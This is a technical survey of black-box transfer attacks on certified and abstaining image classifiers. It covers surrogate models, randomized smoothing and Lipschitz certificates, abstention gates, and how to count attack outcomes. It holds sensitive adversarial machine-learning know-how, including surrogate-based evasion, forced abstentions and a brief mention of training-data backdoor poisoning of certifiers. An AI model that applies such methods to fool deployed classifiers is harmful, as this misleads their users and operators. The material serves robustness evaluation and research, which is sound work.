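# Black-box transfer attacks on image classifiers that certify robustness or abstain

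## Surrogates, targets, certificates and abstentions

In a black-box transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool an image classifier without access to its internals. The attacker takes a different model whose weights they can inspect, called the surrogate, and alters images until the surrogate mislabels them. They then submit the altered images to the classifier they want to fool, called the target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools another.

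Some target classifiers issue certificates, abstain, or do both. A certificate is a proof that small changes to a given picture cannot alter its label. A classifier abstains when it returns no label because some condition fails. Either feature changes what an attack can achieve and how a tester should count the results.

### Adversarial images and their size

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly before the change and wrongly after it, although a person cannot tell the two versions apart. Random changes are far less effective. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples",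 compared the two kinds of change on handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large caused the network to misclassify all of them.

Comparing attacks requires a measure of how much a picture has changed. A picture is stored as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A norm turns the list of changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

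Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this budget as ε = 8.

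Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) sets an ℓ2 budget of about 1.75 on CIFAR-10, but the two budgets allow very different changes. An attacker could use almost all of the ℓ2 budget to turn one black pixel white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Readers can therefore infer little about robustness in one norm from a figure in the other unless someone has done the conversion.

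### Why images made on one model fool another

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that images altered to fool one network can also fool others, and that larger alterations do so much more often. They split the training part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into halves of 30,000 images and trained small networks on each. They then altered test images until one network misclassified all of them, and gave those images to the other networks. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers made the alterations about two-thirds larger, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

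The surrogate attack also appeared in 2013, in a conference paper called *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 date comes from the online copy. The paper considers an attacker who knows neither the target's weights nor its training data. This attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier on it and attack that classifier. The paper reports tests of this approach on detectors of malicious PDF files.

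The reason adversarial examples transfer between models is less settled than the fact that they do. The explanation with the most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Because these patterns are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses a faint pattern misleads all the networks that learned it.

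To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. Yet a fresh network trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The tiny changes must therefore carry real information about the classes. The researchers also trained five network designs on a similar relabelled set. Designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by adversarial images made on the original network. The researchers acknowledge that their account does not cover every adversarial image, because another researcher has built some that avoid these faint patterns and do not transfer.

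*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to produce adversarial vulnerability. Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations must overlap. A small change to one concept's representation then affects the others that overlap with it. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. It remains open how much of the vulnerability of large image classifiers superposition explains.

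An altered picture can fool two models that work differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers a pair of networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal routes. Any altered input harms both equally, but a change made directly to one network's internal values will usually fail on the other. The success of a transfer attack on images depends on how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's for inputs near the original picture.

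Transfer thus depends on the pairing of surrogate and target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches this conclusion for classifiers that detect faked images, where transfer was stronger between models with shared pretraining. The study also cautions that a low success rate may mean only that the surrogate was a poor match, which applies well beyond deepfakes. A failed transfer attack may therefore show only that the target withstood attacks made with that surrogate.

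### Four kinds of access

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights may still be able to send it images and see its outputs. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and separates those that query the target before the final submission from those that do not. It also records how much information the target returns for each query, which may be only a label, scores for a few likely classes, or scores for all classes. Attacks fall into four kinds according to how the attacker uses the queries.

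An attacker who makes no queries prepares the images entirely on a surrogate and only then submits them to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends nothing to the target while making the images.

The attacker can also use queries to train the surrogate, by sending images to the target, recording the labels and training a model to imitate them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, against a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, with access only to its labels. The classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images they made using the surrogate.

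Alternatively, the attacker can use queries to refine the adversarial images. The surrogate supplies a starting image or promising directions of change, and the target's outputs show which changes to keep. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* reports such an attack on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer surrogate against a 110-layer target from the same family of networks.

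A direct query attack has no surrogate. *ZOO* (2017) describes one that makes small changes to the image, measures how the target's scores change, and uses those measurements to work out which way to alter the image. The attacker doesn't need to find a well-matched surrogate but must make many more queries.

An attack is a transfer attack if the attacker finishes the image on a surrogate before submitting it to the target. This includes attacks that make no queries and attacks that query the target to train the surrogate. An attack that also refines the image against the target is a hybrid. Only its first submission is a transfer attack, so a test should report the success of the unrefined images separately. A direct query attack is not a transfer attack. Suya and colleagues reserve "transfer" for attacks without queries, which matters when comparing their figures with those of other papers.

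### Certificates and abstention

A certificate guarantees that no change to a given picture within a stated distance alters the predicted label, however the attacker finds the change. Experiments can show only that known attacks fail, and a better attack may still succeed. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, divide certification methods into deterministic ones, whose guarantee is absolute, and probabilistic ones, which may wrongly certify a vulnerable picture with a small fixed probability such as 0.1%. Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change, are deterministic, while randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture, is probabilistic. A certified label is stable but may be incorrect. Most methods also fail to certify some pictures that are safe, so a missing certificate does not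 prove that an adversarial image exists. Even when the mathematics is sound, the software may have flaws. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier implementations could issue false certificates in ways an attacker could exploit.

A classifier abstains when it returns no label, an output often written ⊥. The condition for abstaining varies between classifiers. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a rule that gives an image the class of the nearest training example but outputs "don't know" if that example is too far away. A group of networks that vote can abstain when too few of them agree. Neither rule requires a certificate. The 2020 study counts only wrong labels as errors, not abstentions. This definition is reasonable, but it makes an error rate meaningless on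 its own, because a classifier that abstains on every image never errs.

Certificates and abstention need not go together, and whether they do matters greatly to an attacker. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) distinguishes offline from online certification. In offline certification, the developer runs the certifier on a set of test pictures and publishes the share that passes. The deployed classifier then labels every picture it receives. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test pictures pass. On the other 400, the attacker faces an ordinary classifier, and any wrong label reaches the user. Printing the certificate beside each label would inform a careful user but would not stop the classifier from returning the label.

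Online certification, as Lorenz and colleagues describe it, is stricter. The certifier checks each incoming picture, and if the check fails, the system returns no label and hands the case to a fallback, perhaps a person. A classifier built this way is a gated classifier. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the gate into the network as an extra output, ⊥, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has eleven possible answers instead of ten. It gives one of the ten class labels only where that label is provably stable within a fixed radius. To get a wrong label from a gated classifier, an attacker needs a picture that the network misclassifies and the certifier accepts. The certifier checks the picture as submitted, which the attacker may already have altered.

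### Outcomes and goals

An attack on a classifier that may abstain can end in a correct answer, a wrong accepted answer (an incorrect label returned without abstention) or an abstention. Most attackers in the literature want a wrong accepted answer, with either any incorrect label or one chosen in advance.

An attacker may also want the classifier to refuse. Lorenz and colleagues point out that every fallback takes staff or computing time, and that a vehicle that must avoid obstacles may have little time for one. Someone who can trigger refusals at will can make the classifier useless without causing a wrong label. The attacks by Lorenz and colleagues plant a hidden trigger during training, and poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. These are not transfer attacks, but anyone able to submit altered pictures can pursue the same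 goal. A refusal counts as a forced abstention only if the classifier would have answered the unaltered picture correctly.

The same refusal can therefore be a failure for one attacker and a success for another, so researchers have to decide how to treat it. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which measures how well smoothing stops attackers from extracting private information, reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. For its attack experiments, it makes the classifier always return a label so that an attack can't fail merely because the model refused to answer.

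Few tests combine a surrogate, a certificate and abstention, and most of the evidence covers only two of the three. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) comes close. It attacked a voting group of networks through a query-trained surrogate, but the group abstained based on a voting threshold, not a certified radius. The attack software could not handle a target that abstains, so the paper trained the surrogate on a version of the group that always answered and applied the abstention rule only when scoring the results. It counted every abstention on an adversarial image as a success for the defender.

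*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) presents a certified classifier but attacks it with direct queries. Each query required 10,000 runs of the underlying network, so the experiment covered only 275 MNIST digits. The computation required is a good reason to keep query experiments on certified classifiers small, but a weaker reason for the scarcity of transfer tests, because an attack without queries only needs to submit each finished image once.

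## What the certificate rules out before any attack

A sound certificate covers every image within its radius, so it limits transfer attacks as much as any other kind. Li, Xie and Li note that research on certification mainly assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the target's weights and architecture. A transfer attacker knows less and cannot leave the certified region without exceeding the perturbation budget.

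An attack that uses the same norm as the certificate and stays within its radius cannot push accuracy below the certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that labels 92.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly and certifies 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Attacks within that radius can therefore lower the network's accuracy by at most 11 percentage points. If a transfer attack lowers it by 3 points, it has achieved at least a quarter of the largest possible drop. Without the certificate, a tester could not tell whether 3 points was close to the limit.

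If measured accuracy falls below the floor, something is wrong with the test or the certificate. The attacker may have exceeded the budget, perhaps because someone measured the change before resizing the image. The tester may have attacked a different version of the network than the developer certified. Or the certificate may be unsound, like some of those in the later section on certified classifiers.

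### The randomized smoothing radius

Most certified targets in the ℓ2 norm use randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes as the current leaders for this norm.

The smoothed classifier, g, returns the winner of a vote by an ordinary network, the base classifier f, over noisy copies of the picture:

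g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the picture and η is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each colour value with standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns class A on at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and p_A is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g then returns A for every picture closer to x than

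R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. When the attacker adds a change δ to x, the cloud moves by δ, and some copies may move out of class A's region. The defender knows only that this region held at least p_A of the original cloud, not what shape it has. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, which is the shape that makes class A lose the most votes when the cloud moves.

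Moving the cloud makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. In the worst case for the defender, class A's region consists of the copies with the lowest ratios, which are all those behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

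Now measure distance along δ in units of σ. The flat boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) units from the centre of the original cloud, because that position leaves a share p_A behind it. The attacker's change moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ units, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. Class A is left with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as the expression inside the outer brackets is positive, which gives ‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

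With more than two classes, the same argument limits how far the runner-up can rise. If the runner-up B starts with a share of at most p_B, the move can lift it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead of B within

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, brings back the shorter formula.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed version changes its label. A particular network may well be stable beyond R, but proving it would take more information than the vote shares.

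In practice, f must label noisy pictures well. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, far more than any radius that can be certified at that σ. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures for this reason. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier has trained only on clean pictures.

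### A worked example in two norms

If σ = 0.25 and at least 90% of the noisy copies receive the top class, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one colour value by 82 of its 255 levels.

The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 1.74, more than five times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not cover an attack that uses the full budget. Such an attack may still fail, but only a test can show whether it does.

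A more confident vote would not help much. To reach a radius of 1.74 at σ = 0.25, f would have to mislabel fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, and confirming that rate by sampling would take about four trillion copies. With 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, the largest radius that sampling can certify is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. A larger σ raises that limit, but the heavier noise makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

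An ℓ2 certificate gives some ℓ∞ protection. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by the square root of 3,072, the number of input values, gives an ℓ∞ radius that the certificate covers. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.32, the ℓ∞ radius is about 1.5/255, so the certificate covers a change of one level to every value in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* credits earlier work with state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness through this kind of conversion.

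A tester who runs an ℓ∞ attack against an ℓ2-certified target should measure the ℓ2 length of each finished change, because it may be shorter than the ℓ∞ limit allows. Attacks do not always move every pixel value by the full amount, and values near black or white may have no room to move. If the change is shorter than the picture's certified radius, it cannot have changed g's label, and the test of that picture provides no new information about robustness.

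### PREDICT, CERTIFY and the error rate α

Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, because that would mean averaging over every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues instead use two sampling procedures, one to label a picture and the other to certify it.

To label a picture, PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of it and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then uses a two-sided binomial test to compute the probability of a lead at least this large if both classes were equally likely to receive a vote. If that probability is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise, it abstains.

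With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, PREDICT answers at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. With 10,000 votes, the leading class needs only about 51.7% of them for PREDICT to answer, so taking more samples reduces abstentions. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of unaltered images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

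CERTIFY finds a radius and usually needs many more samples. It first runs f on a small batch, 100 copies in most of the experiments, to guess the top class. It then runs f on a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and counts the votes for that class. Because the batches are separate, lucky votes in the first can't inflate the class's estimated share. From the count, CERTIFY computes a lower bound on the true share that holds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius, which is σΦ⁻¹ evaluated at the bound. Otherwise, it abstains.

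A target that runs PREDICT can abstain, but it is not a gated classifier because it does not check the certified radius. Suppose the top class has 52% of the vote at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 samples, PREDICT will usually return that class because the vote has a clear winner, but the certified radius is only about 0.013, so a very small change to the picture might reverse the result. To build a gated classifier from smoothing, the developer must run CERTIFY on every incoming picture and return a label only when the radius reaches the chosen threshold.

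The error rate α is the largest probability that one run of a procedure goes wrong because of unlucky noise. PREDICT goes wrong when it returns a class other than g(x), and CERTIFY when it returns a class and radius that do not hold for g. At α = 0.001, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures produces at most ten false certificates on average. The rate does not measure how often g misclassifies a picture or how often attacks outside the radius succeed.

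An attacker cannot raise α by choosing an awkward picture, because the bound holds for every input as long as the noise is fresh. Li, Xie and Li require the randomness in a probabilistic certificate to be independent of the input, and an attacker who could predict the noise could design a picture around it. But each run draws new noise, so an attacker who is allowed to submit the same picture thousands of times will eventually see rare errors.

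The gap between g and its sampled version also affects the floor. Suppose CERTIFY has certified a clean picture and an attacker changes it by less than the radius. The label from g stays the same, but the vote may now be close enough for PREDICT to abstain. For a target that runs PREDICT, certified accuracy is therefore a floor under the share of pictures that it either labels correctly or refuses, apart from the small error rates. An attacker can force refusals by making the vote close, as a later section discusses.

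### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

To state a Lipschitz certificate exactly, let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes. The network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of scores by more than L × d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for a picture x as

C(x) = (top score − second score) / (√2 L)

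Suppose the top score leads the next highest by m, and the classifier has Lipschitz constant L. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d can change the list of scores by at most Ld. The lead shrinks most when the attacker lowers the top score and raises its rival by equal amounts, which reduces the lead by √2 Ld. The top class therefore stays the same for any change smaller than m/(√2 L). With L = 1 and m = 0.5, this radius is about 0.35.

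The calculation takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling, so the same picture always gets the same radius. L is difficult to determine. Because a network is a chain of layers, multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid limit for the whole, but for an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the radius is almost zero. Designers therefore restrict each layer while building or training the network. In LipNeXt, for instance, the learned matrices stay orthogonal, which means they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them.

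Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary 56-layer network gave the right class a lead of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same picture to a radius of about 0.24. A large lead is therefore poor evidence of stability unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known.

The smoothing radius can be derived in the same way. Brau and colleagues point out that if p(x) is the share of noisy copies that f assigns to a class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. The difference between its values for classes A and B therefore changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues. Smoothing thus uses noise to obtain a known Lipschitz limit without restricting the network, but it requires sampling.

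### GloRo: refusal as an extra score

A Lipschitz limit makes it cheap to check each incoming picture, and the GloRo network of Leino and colleagues turns the check into an extra class. Let y_i be the score of class i and K_i an upper limit on how fast that score can change. Let j be the class with the highest score and ε the radius of the gate, which the defender chooses and which need not equal the attacker's budget. The score of the extra class ⊥ is

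y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + (K_i + K_j) ε ]

The classifier returns j only if y_j is higher than y_⊥. Within distance ε of the input, the score of j can fall by at most K_j ε, and the score of any rival i can rise by at most K_i ε. If y_j exceeds each rival's score y_i by more than (K_i + K_j)ε, no rival can overtake j within that distance.

Suppose a network scores "cat" at 3.0 and the runner-up, "dog", at 2.1, with both limits equal to 1. For a gate radius of 0.14, the ⊥ score is 2.1 + 0.28 = 2.38, so the classifier answers "cat". For a radius of 0.5, the ⊥ score is 3.1, so the classifier abstains.

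This formula is cautious because it assumes that the winning score falls and the rival score rises at their maximum rates at the same time. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change. If that limit is √2, as the formula of Brau and colleagues gives for a 1-Lipschitz network, the ⊥ score at a radius of 0.5 drops to about 2.81 and the classifier answers "cat" instead of abstaining. Two gates with the same nominal radius may therefore refuse different pictures, so a report on a gated target should state which formula the gate uses.

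⊥ is never the right answer during training, so the training penalty applies both to wrong labels and to correct labels with too small a lead. This pushes the network towards leads large enough to certify. Since the limits K depend only on the weights, the developer can compute them once, before deployment, and the gate then adds almost no computation to each prediction.

A network's output may change slowly around most real photographs and quickly elsewhere, so a single limit for all pictures can be looser than limits calculated separately around each one. Leino and colleagues prove that if the separate limits certify some finite set, there is another classifier that gives the same labels on that set and certifies all of it with a single global limit. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

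### Why accepted pictures with different labels lie more than 2ε apart

The gate gives more protection than its radius alone would imply. Leino and colleagues state this as a lemma, and a short proof uses the midpoint between two images.

Let F be the classifier underneath the gate. F always gives a label, but the gate accepts a picture only if F gives the same label to everything within a distance ε of it. Two accepted pictures with different labels must therefore be more than 2ε apart. To see why, suppose that the gate accepts x₁ and x₂ with different labels and that they are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint, the value-by-value average of the two, is then at most ε from each. F must give the midpoint the label of x₁ because the gate accepted x₁, and the label of x₂ because the gate accepted x₂. This is impossible because the labels differ.

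The proof works in any norm and assumes only that the certificate is sound. If the gate runs CERTIFY, each of the two checks can fail with probability up to α, so the conclusion fails with probability at most 2α.

If the gate accepts an image with the correct label, an attacker who changes that image by at most 2ε will get either the correct label or a refusal. Without the gate, the same certificates guarantee the correct label only within each image's certified radius, which may be barely above ε.

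The full 2ε guarantee applies only to pictures that the classifier accepts with the correct label before the attack. The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for some other pictures and none for the rest.

| Clean picture | Distance the attacker must move it for a wrong accepted answer |
|---|---|
| Accepted, correct label | More than 2ε |
| Refused, but F's label is correct | More than ε |
| Refused, and F's label is wrong | No guaranteed minimum |
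| Accepted, wrong label | None: the answer is already wrong |

In the second row, any picture that the gate accepts with a wrong label has a ball of radius ε around it in which F gives that wrong label. The clean picture has the correct label under F, so it lies outside the ball. In the third row, the picture is already on the wrong side of F's boundary, and the gate refuses it only because the boundary is near. The attacker needs to push it deeper into the wrong region, and a tiny change may be enough.

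These cases limit how many wrong answers an attacker can get accepted across a whole test set. Suppose someone ran the large LipNeXt network behind a gate of radius 72/255, at which it certifies 68.6% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with the correct label. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of up to 144/255 (about 0.56) could get wrong answers accepted on at most 31.4% of the test set. This limit would hold even if the attacker had a perfect surrogate and unlimited queries. It does not apply to refusals, which the attacker may be able to cause much more easily.

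### An abstain class trained to catch altered pictures

The GloRo design calculates the ⊥ score from the other scores. *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* (Sheikholeslami et al., 2021) proposes a network with an abstain class that has its own weights and is trained to recognise altered pictures. The goal is to prove that every altered version within the radius of a test picture receives either the correct label or a refusal.

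Write z_y for the score of the correct class, z_a for the abstain score and z_k for the score of a wrong class k. The proof must show that, throughout the ball around the clean picture and for every wrong class k,

max(z_y, z_a) > z_k

The correct class can score below the abstain class in one part of the ball and above it in another, provided that no wrong class ever scores highest. One way to prove this is to choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and show that λz_y + (1 − λ)z_a stays above z_k throughout the ball. The larger of z_y and z_a is never below their weighted average, so it also stays above z_k. A standard certifier can look for a lower bound on the difference between the weighted average and z_k.

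An ordinary certificate requires the network to give the correct label throughout the ball. With a trained abstain class, the network can also meet the certificate's condition by abstaining, so the certificate may cover pictures that an ordinary one would miss. Baharlouei and colleagues extended the idea to several abstain classes, so that the network can assign different altered pictures to different classes.

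This proof requires the correct label, which the developer has for test pictures but not for pictures the classifier receives in use. The certificate is therefore offline, and an attacker who starts from a picture for which the proof does not hold may get a wrong answer accepted. A GloRo gate can check each incoming picture because it tests only whether the predicted label is stable.

Ordinary certified accuracy requires the correct label for every altered version of a picture, while the proven accuracy of a network with a trained abstain class also counts a refusal on an altered picture as a success. A higher figure for such a network may partly reflect this easier condition, and the network could refuse every altered picture and still reach its proven accuracy.

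### Certified accuracies reported in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The strongest recent one is BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The figures below are percentages of the test set. The certificates are deterministic and use the ℓ2 norm.

| Network (number of weights) | Extra generated training images | Unaltered | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
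|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (68 million) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (64 million) | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (68 million) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (512 million) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra training images account for much of the improvement. Without them, the 256-million-weight LipNeXt is more accurate on unaltered images than the smaller version but certifies fewer at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset and correct it by adding generated images. With such images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.4 percentage points at the smallest radius but only 1.3 at the largest, and it has more than seven times as many weights.

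These are the best results in a comparison of Lipschitz networks, so they don't show how those networks rank against smoothing. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images. Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at that radius with smoothing in 2019, although their guarantee is probabilistic and they certified a sample of 500 images. Lipschitz certificates are exact and take little compute, but on this evidence smoothing can still certify a larger share of images at large radii.

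The radii in the table are short for a tester who plans an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 fully covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 1.9/255. If the attacker may change every value by one level, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most about 0.22, so the 68.6% certified at 72/255 (about 0.28) is a valid lower bound. At the usual budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 length can reach 1.74, and none of the table's figures is a valid lower bound. Even a gate at 108/255, with its doubled distance of 0.85, covers less than half of that length.

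### The cost of smoothing at run time

A Lipschitz gate needs one run of the network per picture, whereas CERTIFY typically needs between 10,000 and 100,000. On a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture. At 15 seconds each, the CIFAR-10 test set takes almost 42 hours. PREDICT is much faster, and labelled an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds with 100 samples. A developer who needs quick answers may therefore deploy PREDICT and publish certificates computed offline, so the attacker faces an ungated target.

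Two papers from 2026 try to make certification fast enough to run on every incoming image. Lin and colleagues run the network once and treat it as approximately linear around the image. They use this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the class scores, then sample from that estimate instead of running the network on noisy copies. They report nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

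Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but the confidence interval in their procedure accounts only for error from sampling the estimated distribution, not for error in the estimate itself. The linear approximation is most reliable for small amounts of noise. Before treating these radii as lower bounds, a tester could run the original CERTIFY on some of the same images and compare the results.

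*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. Given a clean picture, this network estimates the share of noisy copies that would receive the top class. The paper calls the network a surrogate, but it belongs to the defender and is unrelated to the attacker's surrogate. To guard against overestimates, *RRISE* compares the network's predictions with real votes on a separate calibration set and chooses a safety margin. It subtracts this margin from each later prediction and puts the result into the usual formula for the radius.

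On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this method certified 70.26% of test pictures correctly at some positive radius, compared with 70.88% for sampling with 10,000 copies. Preparing the second network takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 pictures. Other methods still use sampling and save less computation. Two that stop early or adjust the number of copies to the picture needed 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average in the same experiment.

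RRISE is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The main comparison allows every method a 25% failure rate, while Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%. Park and colleagues also test stricter settings, down to 1%. Even then, the guarantee assumes that the pictures in use and those in the calibration set are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that if the kind of pictures changed, the system would need monitoring or a new calibration.

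An attacker deliberately submits pictures that violate that assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for certificates computed offline on ordinary test pictures, and the resulting radius also covers altered versions of those pictures. A gate based on RRISE would have to evaluate the altered pictures themselves, which the attacker may have selected because the second network overestimates their stability. CERTIFY's error rate holds for any picture an attacker submits, so a developer who replaces CERTIFY with RRISE in a gate loses the part of the guarantee that matters most against attack.

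## Choosing or training the surrogate

A certificate limits the damage any attack can do. The surrogate largely determines how close a transfer attack comes to that limit. An attacker can use a public model trained normally or to resist attack, combine several models in an ensemble, or train a surrogate on the target's outputs. Only the last option requires querying the target before the attack.

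### Public models and ensembles

Normally trained surrogates are easy to obtain. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, gathered 17 CIFAR-10 models from one code repository and 81 ImageNet models that come with PyTorch. Small differences in how a surrogate was trained can change how well attacks transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compares surrogates with different training recipes. At a budget of 8/255, images made on a plainly trained surrogate fooled a 50-layer target 79.9% of the time. The rate fell to 57.1% when the surrogate's training included Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, and to 31.3% with a stronger setting of Mixup. Many modern models use similar recipes to gain accuracy, so the most accurate public model may be a poor surrogate.

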